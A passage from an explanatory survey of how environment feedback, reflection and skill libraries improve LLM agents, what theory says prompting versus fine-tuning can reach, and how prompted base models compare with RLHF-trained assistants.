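Sun and colleagues described each action as a Python function and gave an example of the text the game returns when the action succeeds. Their worked examples also contain rules that the list of functions leaves out. For example, the one for cleaning lettuce includes a comment that the agent should go to the sink first.

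Adding more text to a prompt does not always help. In *LLaMA Rider*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that a long list of actions led the open-weight Llama 2 to propose more actions unrelated to the task. A long history also affected its choices, so they kept only the last three actions. Newer models handle long contexts better, so these limits may no longer apply.

### One task, step by step

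The episode below is fictional, but its commands and replies follow the style of ALFWorld. The goal is to put a clean mug on the dining table, and the agent starts in the middle of a kitchen.

| Turn | Action the model chooses | Text the environment returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to countertop 1 | On the countertop 1, you see a knife 1, a mug 1, and a saltshaker 1. |
| 2 | take mug 1 from countertop 1 | You pick up the mug 1 from the countertop 1. |
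| 3 | clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1 | Nothing happens. |
| 4 | go to sinkbasin 1 | On the sinkbasin 1, you see nothing. |
| 5 | clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1 | You clean the mug 1 using the sinkbasin 1. |

Two more actions, going to the dining table and putting the mug down, complete the task. The command at turn 3 fails because the agent is still at the countertop, but it works at turn 5, after the agent has moved.

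The parameters are the same throughout. Only the context changes, by one action and one reply per turn:

$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x_t; \theta), \qquad x_{t+1} = (x_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

The model becomes more likely to go to the sink at turn 4 because $x_4$ contains the failed command and the words "Nothing happens". If the user starts a new episode with the original prompt, the model is as likely as before to try cleaning the mug from across the room.

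"Nothing happens" gives no reason for the failure, so the model has to infer one from the earlier text and from what it learned about sinks in training. Other feedback is more specific. AdaPlanner's message for a failed cleaning step specifies where the agent should have been and what it should have been holding. In the Minecraft experiments described below, a failed attempt to make armour can produce a message that the agent needs seven more iron ingots. People write these messages, so the quality of the feedback depends partly on who built the environment or its interface.

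### Weighting actions by their chance of success

SayCan, a Google system for a kitchen robot, grounds the model's choices without telling it what happened. A language model asked to help with a spilled drink might suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot has none. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, therefore had the model score a fixed list of skills that the robot already had, such as "find a sponge". They multiplied each score by an estimate of the skill's chance of success in the robot's current situation:

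$$\text{score}(\text{skill}) = p(\text{skill is a useful next step} \mid \text{instruction}) \times p(\text{skill succeeds} \mid \text{current state})$$

Suppose the model gives "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.5 and "find a sponge" a score of 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the two actions' chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

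Ahn and colleagues estimated the chances of success with separate networks, which they trained by reinforcement learning using the robot's camera images. Environment feedback therefore changed the parameters of these networks, but not those of the language model, Google's PaLM. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of the plans correct, compared with 67% when the system ignored the chances of success. The difference was greatest on 11 instructions that depended on the robot's current state, where the figures were 64% and 18%.

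SayCan adds each chosen skill to the model's context even if the robot fails to carry it out. If the robot drops the sponge, the text still lists "pick up the sponge" as a completed step. The success estimates may lead the robot to try again, but the language model receives no report of the failure. Like the BabyAI-Text agent, SayCan also needs access to the model's token probabilities. Song and colleagues say that scoring every skill at every step becomes slow and expensive as the number of objects grows.

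### Telling the model what happened

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, closed this loop by turning the results of actions into text. They used language models with fixed parameters and a few worked examples in the prompt, and tested three kinds of feedback:

- **Success detection** reports whether the last action worked.
- **Scene description** lists the objects present or the subgoals achieved so far.
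- **Human answers** respond to questions that the model asks.

The researchers' largest controlled comparison used a simulated robot arm with up to four coloured blocks and three bowls. They added random noise to the arm's vision and movements, and ran each version of the system 50 times on each of eight tasks. Scripts that read the true state of the simulation supplied the feedback, so it was more reliable than feedback from a camera would be.

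| Task | Object list only | With success reports | With progress reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Blocks in matching bowls | 56% | 70% | 82% |
| Blocks in mismatched bowls | 62% | 76% | 86% |
| All blocks in one bowl | 52% | 46% | 56% |
| All blocks in one corner or on one side | 30% | 28% | 30% |
| Blocks in different corners | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| Stack all blocks | 4% | 10% | 26% |
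| Stack all blocks in one corner or on one side | 0% | 4% | 6% |

For the progress reports, the model first wrote a list of conditions that would complete the task, such as "Cyan block is on the top left corner". After every move, a script listed the conditions that were now true. If the arm knocks over an earlier block, that block's condition is no longer listed, and the model can move the block again. A success report would not show this because it covers only the latest move.

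The prompt for the matching-bowls task had no worked example, so copying one does not explain the rise from 56% to 82%. But the version with progress reports also let the model write a line of reasoning after each report, which may explain some of the gain. The smaller differences in the table could be chance, since one episode out of 50 changes a result by two percentage points.

Feedback helped much less when the arm could not do the job reliably. Even with progress reports, the system stacked all the blocks only 26% of the time. A separate policy trained on that task, with an oracle to tell it when to stop, succeeded 32% of the time. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in placing blocks accurately, since the noise shifted placements by about two centimetres.

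Huang and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, with ten runs on each of two tasks. One task was to finish a three-block tower in which the bottom block was hidden at first. Across both tasks, the success rate was 20% when the model received an object list only at the start, 45% when the list was updated after each action, and 90% when success reports were also added. The updated list includes hidden objects once they are revealed, and success reports let the model retry a move that failed.

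In 120 trials in a real kitchen, SayCan completed 31% of tasks. Success reports raised this to 49%, and adding lists of visible objects raised it to 60%. In some trials, people deliberately made the robot's actions fail. SayCan completed none of the tasks in two of the three groups in those trials, while the system with both kinds of feedback completed 75% and 44%.

Human answers were examined only in a case study, without a success rate. In one example, the robot could not lift a purple block. After a person said the block was too heavy, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

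Both sets of tabletop tests used a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT as the planner, which had already been trained with RLHF. The kitchen tests used PaLM, which had only been pretrained, so closed-loop feedback can also help a base model. The results cannot show how much RLHF contributed to planning, because PaLM is about 400 times larger than the InstructGPT model and did different tasks.

### Reasoning between actions

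*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for reasoning and acting, lets the model write thoughts as well as commands. It treats a thought as an action that adds text to the context but doesn't change the environment. For instance, after finding a mug, the model might write that it now needs a lamp and that lamps are usually on desks. It can then base its next command on that thought.

ReAct tested this on the 134 ALFWorld tasks with PaLM, whose parameters stayed fixed. The prompt for each type of task contained two worked episodes. The best of six ReAct prompts completed 71% of the tasks, compared with 45% for the best prompt made from the same episodes without the thoughts. A version limited to the kind of comments used in Inner Monologue, about the current state and what remained to be done, reached 53%. The averages over all six prompts are closer, at 57% for ReAct and 48% for the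 limited version.

Sun and colleagues class ReAct as an implicit closed loop with a fixed plan. This is debatable, because a ReAct agent can write a new plan in one of its thoughts, though it does not have to. AdaPlanner, by contrast, requires a new plan whenever a check fails.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ReAct's results come from worked examples that closely resemble the test task, not from alternating thoughts and actions. It reports that trivial changes to those examples, such as using synonyms, can hurt performance. Similar examples cannot explain the whole gap Yao and colleagues measured, because both of their prompts used the same episodes, but they may explain why either prompt worked as well as it did. The criticism is a good reason to test an agent on tasks unlike its examples.

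An environment can also supply facts. Yao and colleagues used a method called ReAct to let the model search Wikipedia while answering questions that required information from several articles. In a sample of wrong answers, invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the errors when the model reasoned without searching, and none with ReAct. The model made more reasoning errors with ReAct, often by repeating itself, and unhelpful search results caused 23% of ReAct's failures. Tying answers to a source made them easier to check, but overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 27% compared with 29% without searching.

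### Keeping lessons and skills

Most of these agents lose what they have learned when an episode ends. AdaPlanner can save a successful plan and use it as a worked example in later tasks if a test shows that it helps. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model instead wrote a short lesson after each failed attempt, and the prompt for the next attempt included up to three recent lessons.

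In one ALFWorld episode, the task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent took a mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp, then went to desk 2 and tried twice to use a lamp that was not there. Afterwards, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp. The model was wrong about the order, since the agent again took the mug first, but its note about where to find the lamp was useful.

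With up to 12 attempts per task, Reflexion completed 130 of the 134 tasks. A ReAct agent that also retried but wrote no lessons stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished about 22 percentage points behind. ReAct's 71% is not comparable because it allowed only one attempt per task. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the lessons did not help, and the researchers stopped after four attempts.

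A programming experiment measured the effects of test feedback and written reflections separately. GPT-4 solved 60% of 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust in one attempt. When it also wrote and ran its own tests, then wrote reflections on the failures, it solved 68%. Running the tests without writing reflections left the score at 60%, and reflecting without tests lowered it to 52%. Without test results to show when a program was already correct, the model sometimes made harmful changes.

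*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft agent that uses GPT-4 through its API, with no access to the model's parameters. GPT-4 proposes a task and writes a program for it, which runs in the game. The next prompt includes error messages, reports from the game and criticism from a separately prompted GPT-4, which checks whether the task is complete. If it is, the agent saves the program in a library under a description of what it does. For each new task, the agent adds the five most relevant programs to the context.

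Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting. Without the check on whether a task was complete, it found 73% fewer. The library also helped in a new Minecraft world, where the agent had to make four items it had not been asked to make before. With the library, it succeeded in all 12 attempts and averaged about 18 to 21 rounds per item. Without it, the agent failed once and needed 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT, another agent program, succeeded in four of 12 attempts with the library and none without it.

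Such a library stores what the agent has learned outside both the parameters and the context, and adds it to the context when needed. Feng and colleagues object that the model itself does not improve, so the agent still depends on what the model learned in training. They are right that the parameters don't change, and Voyager did rely on a strong model. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 for writing code cut the number of items found by a factor of 5.7. But the AutoGPT result shows that the stored programs were also useful to an agent that hadn't written them. People can also read and correct the programs, and move them to a newer model.

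Agents built on closed-source models now keep similar material in ordinary files. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads a project file called CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, where a team can note how to run its tests or which folders to leave alone. Anthropic's Agent Skills, introduced in October 2025, are folders of instructions and scripts. The agent starts with only a short description of each skill in its context and loads the rest when a task calls for it. Reflexion is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) combines it with ReAct in an agent that writes a new plan after an action scores zero and keeps the three most recent plans.

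### What the language model does not supply

A language model produces text, so other components have to turn that text into actions and turn the results back into text.

| Component | Inner Monologue's kitchen robot | Voyager in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Motor skills | Separately trained and scripted controllers | Mineflayer, a software library that controls the character |
| Perception | Cameras for the controllers, and a person who listed visible objects for the planner | Text from the game, with no vision |
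| Success detection | A trained image classifier | A second GPT-4 prompt |
| Limits on action | A fixed list of skills | The functions available to the program and the rules of the game |

The motor skills took far more data than the prompts. Huang and colleagues trained the kitchen robot's controllers on 68,000 demonstrations by people operating robots remotely and 12,000 successful runs by the robots themselves, collected over 11 months with ten robots. Even so, these skills often limited the results. When Ahn and colleagues moved SayCan from the mock kitchen to a real one, the share of correct plans fell by three percentage points, while the share of tasks completed fell by 14. On 21 requests involving drawers, every plan was correct, but the robot carried out only a third of them.

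Perception and success detection also make mistakes, which are then added to the context as facts. Huang and colleagues tried two object detectors that could have replaced the person in the kitchen, and the more accurate one missed 28% of the objects. Voyager's GPT-4 checker sometimes failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. A false report of failure like this wastes time on another attempt. If the checker wrongly reports success, the model can go on to build on a step that failed.

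Developers can improve these components without access to the closed-source model's parameters, for example by training a better success detector, adding a motor skill or writing clearer error messages. They can also replace the language model. SayCan completed 74% of its tasks in the mock kitchen with PaLM and 61% with FLAN, a smaller Google model.

Limits on a robot's actions can also be set outside the model, where a bad plan cannot remove them. In Inner Monologue's real-world tabletop experiments, the arm lowered its gripper until it detected a set contact force, and during the sorting task, software kept it above a minimum height. If the arm missed a strawberry while following the model's instruction to pick it up, this kept it from lifting the plate instead.

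## What does theory say each method can and cannot reach?

Roughly, prompting is a search among the behaviours that a fixed model can already produce, while fine-tuning (any further training of the parameters, including RLHF) changes which behaviours the model can produce. How well this description holds depends a good deal on what counts as a behaviour and what a prompt may contain.

Suppose a user places a prompt $s$ of at most $L$ tokens before a message $q$. The reachable set contains every way of answering that some choice of $s$ produces:

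$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \{\, p(\cdot \mid s, q; \theta) \;:\; \mathrm{len}(s) \le L \,\}$$

The user picks from this set, while training replaces $\theta$ and therefore the whole set.

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) uses a counting argument to show how small the set of behaviors reachable by prompting can be. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^V$ rules that assign a one-token answer to every one-token message, but only $V$ one-token prompts. If $V$ is 3, there are 27 rules and 3 prompts, so these prompts can't produce most of the rules.

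A language model's last step turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so every string has a probability above zero under every prompt. The limit therefore applies to how likely each string is, and it is more useful to ask how often a model will produce something than whether it can.

### RLHF as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula for the RLHF optimum has the form of Bayes' rule:

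$$\underbrace{p^*(y \mid x)}_{\text{posterior}} \;\propto\; \underbrace{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}_{\text{prior}} \;\times\; \underbrace{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}_{\text{evidence}}$$

The reference model is the prior, and the reward is evidence about which answers people want. On this reading, the KL penalty keeps the prior in the calculation, so training would need the penalty even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

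In the Bayesian reading, the target is also separate from the method of reaching it. PPO approaches the target by changing parameters, but someone who can only sample from the model can reach the same target by filtering. They accept each answer with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. In the earlier example, where answers A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, setting β = 1 means accepting A 14% of the time, B 37% of the time and C always. The accepted answers are 28% A, 38% B and 34% C, which is exactly the RLHF optimum. Each accepted answer takes about 3.4 samples, or 6.6 at β = 0.5. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same equivalence to an agent's whole sequence of states, aiming to simulate reinforcement learning for agents whose parameters are inaccessible.

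Real training only approximates this update. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

### Conditions that fixed words cannot express

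A prompt also conditions the text a model produces, but only by fixing its opening words. No opening words are equivalent to the condition that people will rate the finished text highly.

A user who wants a highly rated essay from a base model could begin the prompt with "The following essay won a national prize". The model then produces the kinds of essays that follow such a sentence, including parodies and false boasts. If people would rate 2% of all essays highly and 30% of those that follow this sentence, the prompt helps a great deal, but conditioning on a high rating itself would raise the share to 100%. Similarly, a peaceful opening makes later violence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

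The gap is sometimes small. A good base model given the header of a chess game will produce mostly legal moves, although the header doesn't mention legality. And an assistant that has been through RLHF may respond well to "write something people will rate highly", because training has already linked those words to the kind of writing people rate highly.

Fine-tuning can express both kinds of condition if the reward measures them. It can even imitate a prompt, because a large enough reward for texts that begin with certain words makes the Bayesian update the same as fixing those words.

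### How evidence in the context adds up

Bayes' rule also gives a simple model of prompting. Treat the language model as a mixture of styles, each with a prior weight, and treat each sentence of context as evidence about which style is in use. Suppose a style has a prior weight of 1%, and each sentence multiplies its odds by three. After five sentences:

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 3^5 \approx 2.45, \qquad w \approx 71\%$$

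After ten sentences the weight is 99.8%. A style with a starting weight of one in a million passes 50% after 13 sentences, but a style with a starting weight of zero stays at zero.

Real models seem to need more context than this. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) finds that evidence from worked examples grows more slowly than the number of examples, though behaviour still follows an S-shaped curve with a fairly sudden change in the middle. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of sentences, for instance, reaching 71% would take 25 sentences instead of five.

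Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn this picture into a theorem, within a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. It scores every sentence from −1 to 1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and makes three main assumptions:

- The model's output is a mixture of two components, and the one that shows the behaviour in question has a weight $\alpha$ above zero.
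- That component always shows the behaviour to at least a certain degree, whatever the prompt.
- The components remain distinguishable. On average, each further sentence typical of the first component raises its log-odds by more than $\beta_d$, however long the text already is. (This is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.)

A prompt then exists that brings the whole model's average score to within $\epsilon$ of the degree the component guarantees, and its length in sentences is

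$$\frac{1}{\beta_d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

If $\alpha$ = 1%, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 and the odds triple with each sentence, this comes to about eight sentences. Making the behaviour a hundred times rarer adds only about four more. Wolf and colleagues stated the theorem for unwanted behaviour, but the same algebra applies to wanted behaviour.

The theory's assumptions are its weak point. Nobody can extract such components from a real model, so the researchers used a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to show the behaviour in place of one. The results fitted the theory. Their estimate of $\beta_d$ was about five times lower for the base model than for the RLHF-trained one, from which they conjecture that RLHF might make a behaviour rarer while also making it easier for context to single out.

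### What a finite reward leaves behind

RLHF has a similar limit. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is above zero when the reward is finite, so the ideal update rescales the probabilities of answers without ruling any out. At β = 1, an answer that scores ten points below another has its relative odds cut by a factor of about 22,000, but no further. The unwanted component in the mixture therefore keeps some weight, and the theorem still applies to it.

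Korbak and colleagues contrast this with a strict yes-or-no condition, such as a ban on swear words. The target distribution then gives zero probability to every text containing a swear word and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. A trained network can only approximate those zeros, but a filter that discards every text containing a listed word can enforce them.

A behaviour that RLHF can reach in principle may be out of reach in practice if the base model almost never produces it. Suppose it produces a useful behaviour in one answer in a billion. By the formula for the optimum, a reward $\beta \ln 10^9$ (about 20.7β) higher than that of other answers would raise the behaviour to half of all answers. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, that is only 0.41 points. But PPO can reinforce only what the model writes, and InstructGPT's training sampled 256,000 answers. At its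 starting frequency, the behaviour would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of appearing at all. Training might still reach it in stages, by reinforcing more common answers that make the rare one more likely.

Under the tripling rule, 19 sentences of context would bring the same behaviour to even odds, provided someone knows what to write. That is easy enough for an unusual prose style, but for a difficult proof, the sentences needed may make up most of the proof.

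### When an ideal prompt exists

The mixture picture assumes that the wanted behaviour is one of the components. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case where it is not. The paper starts from the idea that a network trained to predict sequences from many different tasks learns, in the ideal case, to act as a Bayesian predictor, which begins with a prior over the tasks and updates on everything in its context.

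If the target is a single task that had some weight in pretraining, a long enough prompt can make the ideal predictor nearly optimal for it. This may fail if the target is a mixture of several tasks or a task substantially unlike any in pretraining.

The researchers tested this by training small networks on sequences of 100 coin tosses. Each sequence came from a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the ideal predictor puts the probability that the next toss is heads at $(k+1)/(n+2)$. They then tried to adapt the networks to two targets, either by prompting them or by training their weights.

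The first target was a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. No prompt of six ordinary tosses reached the optimum. The ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 25% after one head in six tosses, and 12.5% after none. A soft prompt of the same length reached the optimum. Soft prompts are vectors of numbers that an optimiser chooses and feeds to the network in place of tokens, so they need not correspond to any text. Using them requires access that ordinary users of closed models don't have.

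The second target was a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. Every kind of prompt failed to reach this target, including soft prompts of 25 vectors. Training all the weights succeeded, and so did LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small addition to the weights.

An ideal predictor for the two-coin target gives heads a probability of 50% at first, 68% after one head, and never more than 80%. The pretrained predictor starts close to this, at 50% and then 67%, but reaches 92% after ten heads in a row. A prompt of five heads and five tails concentrates its distribution over possible coins around a fair one, so one more head raises the probability of heads to only 54%. More tosses narrow this distribution towards a single coin, and no sequence can give it two separate peaks.

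The result depends on the prior. If pretraining had included only those two coins, a balanced prompt would leave both possible. Genewein and colleagues also construct a predictor that can reach any mixture of coins because it treats its prompt as a program describing the target. They call this construction artificial, but an English instruction such as "the coin is one of two kinds" is arguably closer to a program than to a string of tosses, so the two-coin limit may matter less for large language models. Genewein and colleagues add that it is hard to say what counts as a new task for a model when nobody knows its exact pretraining distribution.

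### What a prefix does to attention

Petrov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the network's architecture. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass information between tokens through attention. At each position $i$, an attention head gives every available position $j$ a weight $A_{ij}$. The weights sum to one, and the head's output $t_i$ is the weighted sum of vectors computed from the tokens.

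Now put one extra vector $s$ in front of the content, and let $a_i$ be the share of attention that position $i$ gives to it. If the content's own vectors are unchanged, then

$$A'_{ij} = (1 - a_i)\,A_{ij}, \qquad t'_i = a_i\, W_V s + (1 - a_i)\, t_i$$

where $W_V$ is one of the layer's fixed weight matrices. Suppose the word "it" gives 0.6 of its attention to "tomato", 0.3 to "salad" and 0.1 to other words. If the prefix takes half, they receive 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. "Tomato" still gets twice as much as "salad", and no prefix can change that ratio in this layer. It can only shrink the old output and push it in the fixed direction $W_V s$. A longer prefix offers more directions. Training the weights can change the ratio itself.

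One experiment tested prefix-tuning, which optimises vectors at every layer and is therefore more powerful than any prompt made of words. Researchers trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. Prefix-tuning scored 0% on the same task because the head still attended to the smallest digits first.

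Prefixes did much better at selecting skills the model already had. A model trained on four tasks, with nothing in the input to indicate which one was wanted, got each right about a quarter of the time. A suitable prefix raised accuracy to between 90% and 98%. A deeper model could also combine two of its skills, sorting the digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit appeared. On a smaller model, LoRA learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values scored 0%.

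These were toy models, and the restriction is exact only within one layer. The prefix changes that layer's output, which is the next layer's input, so it can change attention in later layers. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes, especially long ones, significantly alter attention patterns in language models. This is consistent with the algebra, since a long prefix takes a larger share of attention and its effects carry into later layers. Petrov and colleagues argue that even these later effects are more limited than those of training. Their proof may not cover a prompt placed after the content, because the prompt's internal vectors then depend on that content.

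### Why other proofs find no such limit

Several proofs appear to show the opposite. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function. This is compatible with the earlier result because it requires only that some suitable set of weights exists, while the earlier result is about whatever weights pretraining produced. With suitable weights, the prefix can store the function as a kind of lookup table, so the model never needs a new pattern of attention over the content. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) also relies on a specially built transformer.

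Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, remove the need for special weights. They prove that a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class of fairly smooth ones, if it receives the right soft prompt. Each vector in the prompt represents a point $x_i$ at which the function has a known value $y_i$. Attention then computes an average of those values that favours the points nearest the query $x$:

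$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2 / 2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2 / 2h^2}}$$

The constant $h$ sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. The prompt contains all the information about the function, and the network only does the averaging. The query is a single vector, so there is no relative attention among content tokens to change. The prompt can also become very long. For functions of bounded slope, halving the error bound takes about 2.8 times as many prompt vectors if the inputs vary along one dimension, and 64 times as many if they vary along ten.

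Other fixed networks have limits, even with soft prompts. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs two examples that share a token and proves that, under mild assumptions, no soft prompt can make a given single-layer transformer reproduce both. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a review, lists prompting for discrete functions as an open problem. Most people can prompt a closed-source model only with discrete tokens.

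### Prompts made of words

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether one text prompt can make a fixed transformer answer a whole set of questions correctly. For some sets of questions, no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers if the prompt's length may grow only polynomially with the length of the answers.

They also prove that a prompt much shorter than the answer barely changes the model's average prediction error per token. Such a prompt can still affect the whole answer. "Answer in French" can decide the language of a thousand-word reply, yet it hardly changes the average error, because after the first French sentence the model would probably have continued in French even without the prompt.

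If a prompt is long enough compared with the question and answer, the model gives an answer nearly the same probability for any two questions of equal length that end in the same token. The proof does not establish how long the prompt must be for this to happen in commercial models, which can evidently answer different questions after long prompts.

Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no efficient method can find it in every case unless P = NP. Prompt optimisation can still find good prompts, but they may work only on the examples used in the search. Yu and colleagues prove that a general guarantee against this requires a number of examples at least proportional to the prompt's length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, their bound requires about 850,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a 100-token prompt's success rate on new examples is within ten percentage points of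 its rate in the search. The number is large because the guarantee covers every possible string of that length, including gibberish.

### Context as a temporary change of weights

Recent work makes the line between context and parameters less sharp. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that a context has the same effect on a transformer block's output as a small change to its weights, which the computer never actually makes. The core of the idea is short. Suppose a layer with weights $W$ receives the vector $v$ without the context and $v + \delta$ with it. Then

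$$W(v + \delta) = (W + \Delta W)\,v, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,v^\top}{\|v\|^2}$$

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) describes such updates as steps of gradient descent, the procedure used in ordinary training. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) expresses the cache in which a transformer stores its processed context exactly as a change of weights whose step sizes depend on the query.

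Because $\Delta W$ contains $v$, a new question generally requires a different change of weights, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that must serve every question. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes In-Context Compilation, one method intended to make the effect of a context permanent. It calculates the shift that the context causes in the network's activations and writes that shift into the weights.

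*Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* finds that in medium-sized models, in-context learning keeps a rich internal representation of the input but stays closer to the priors formed in pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning suppresses features that the task does not need, which may explain why it generalises less well from a few examples. The paper did not test RLHF, whose KL penalty might preserve more of those features.

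## Can prompting alone make a base model behave like a trained assistant?

A good prompt can get a strong base model to answer a single question much as a trained assistant would. The model behaves less like an assistant as the conversation continues, and it needs the prompt again in every new conversation. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether such results mean that post-training adds little or that the tests missed much of what it adds.

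### InstructGPT against a prompted GPT-3

In OpenAI's tests, contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt to get it to follow instructions, contractors preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry formula converts an 85% preference to a lead of 1.73 points and a 71% preference to a lead of 0.90, which suggests that the prompt closed roughly 48% of the gap. Given the margins of error, the share could be from about a quarter to nearly two thirds.

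To find the prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 and wrote their two best candidates. They used the one whose answers the reward model scored highest. A longer search might have narrowed the gap further. The test questions also favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier versions of it. But the contractors preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the prompted GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

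Preference ratings only partly measure what training changed. The contractors had not written the requests, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. They could also prefer an answer that was still bad. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 rambled about enlightenment and smelly feet, while InstructGPT listed theories about the benefits. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

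InstructGPT also did better on more specific tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, it invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The results for toxic language depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two models' outputs were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. On this measure, training mainly made the model follow instructions more closely, including harmful ones.

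### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a small number of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

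"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, and the researchers wrote most of the others. They chose varied questions but kept the answers in a consistent style. On 300 new prompts, people judged LIMA at least as good as OpenAI's RLHF-trained DaVinci003 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4 43% of the time.

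The comparison with DaVinci003 does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models have different base models. LIMA was also less dependable than a commercial product. It answered only six of ten malicious requests safely, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

The strongest support for the hypothesis comes from longer conversations. LIMA was trained on 1,000 examples, each a single question and answer, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. After the researchers added 30 longer dialogues and retrained it, it failed on one of 46. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a model how conversation works, so LIMA had probably learned most of that in pretraining. But the training changed LIMA's parameters, so these results don't show whether a prompt could have done the same.

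### Three examples and a system prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis without changing any parameters. First, they measured where a trained assistant's output differs from its base model's. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, to answer 1,000 requests, always taking the most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's token.

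The base model ranked the trained assistant's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic or cautionary, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". In an answer about dogs, the models agreed on the key word "Chihuahua" and the facts about the breed's size. They differed most near the start of an answer.

These figures make the two models look more alike than they would be in use, because at each position the base model was given the chat model's answer so far and never had to write it itself. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% of positions is about 16 tokens, and any of them could change what follows. For example, an answer that begins "I'm sorry" is likely to end very differently from one that begins "Sure".

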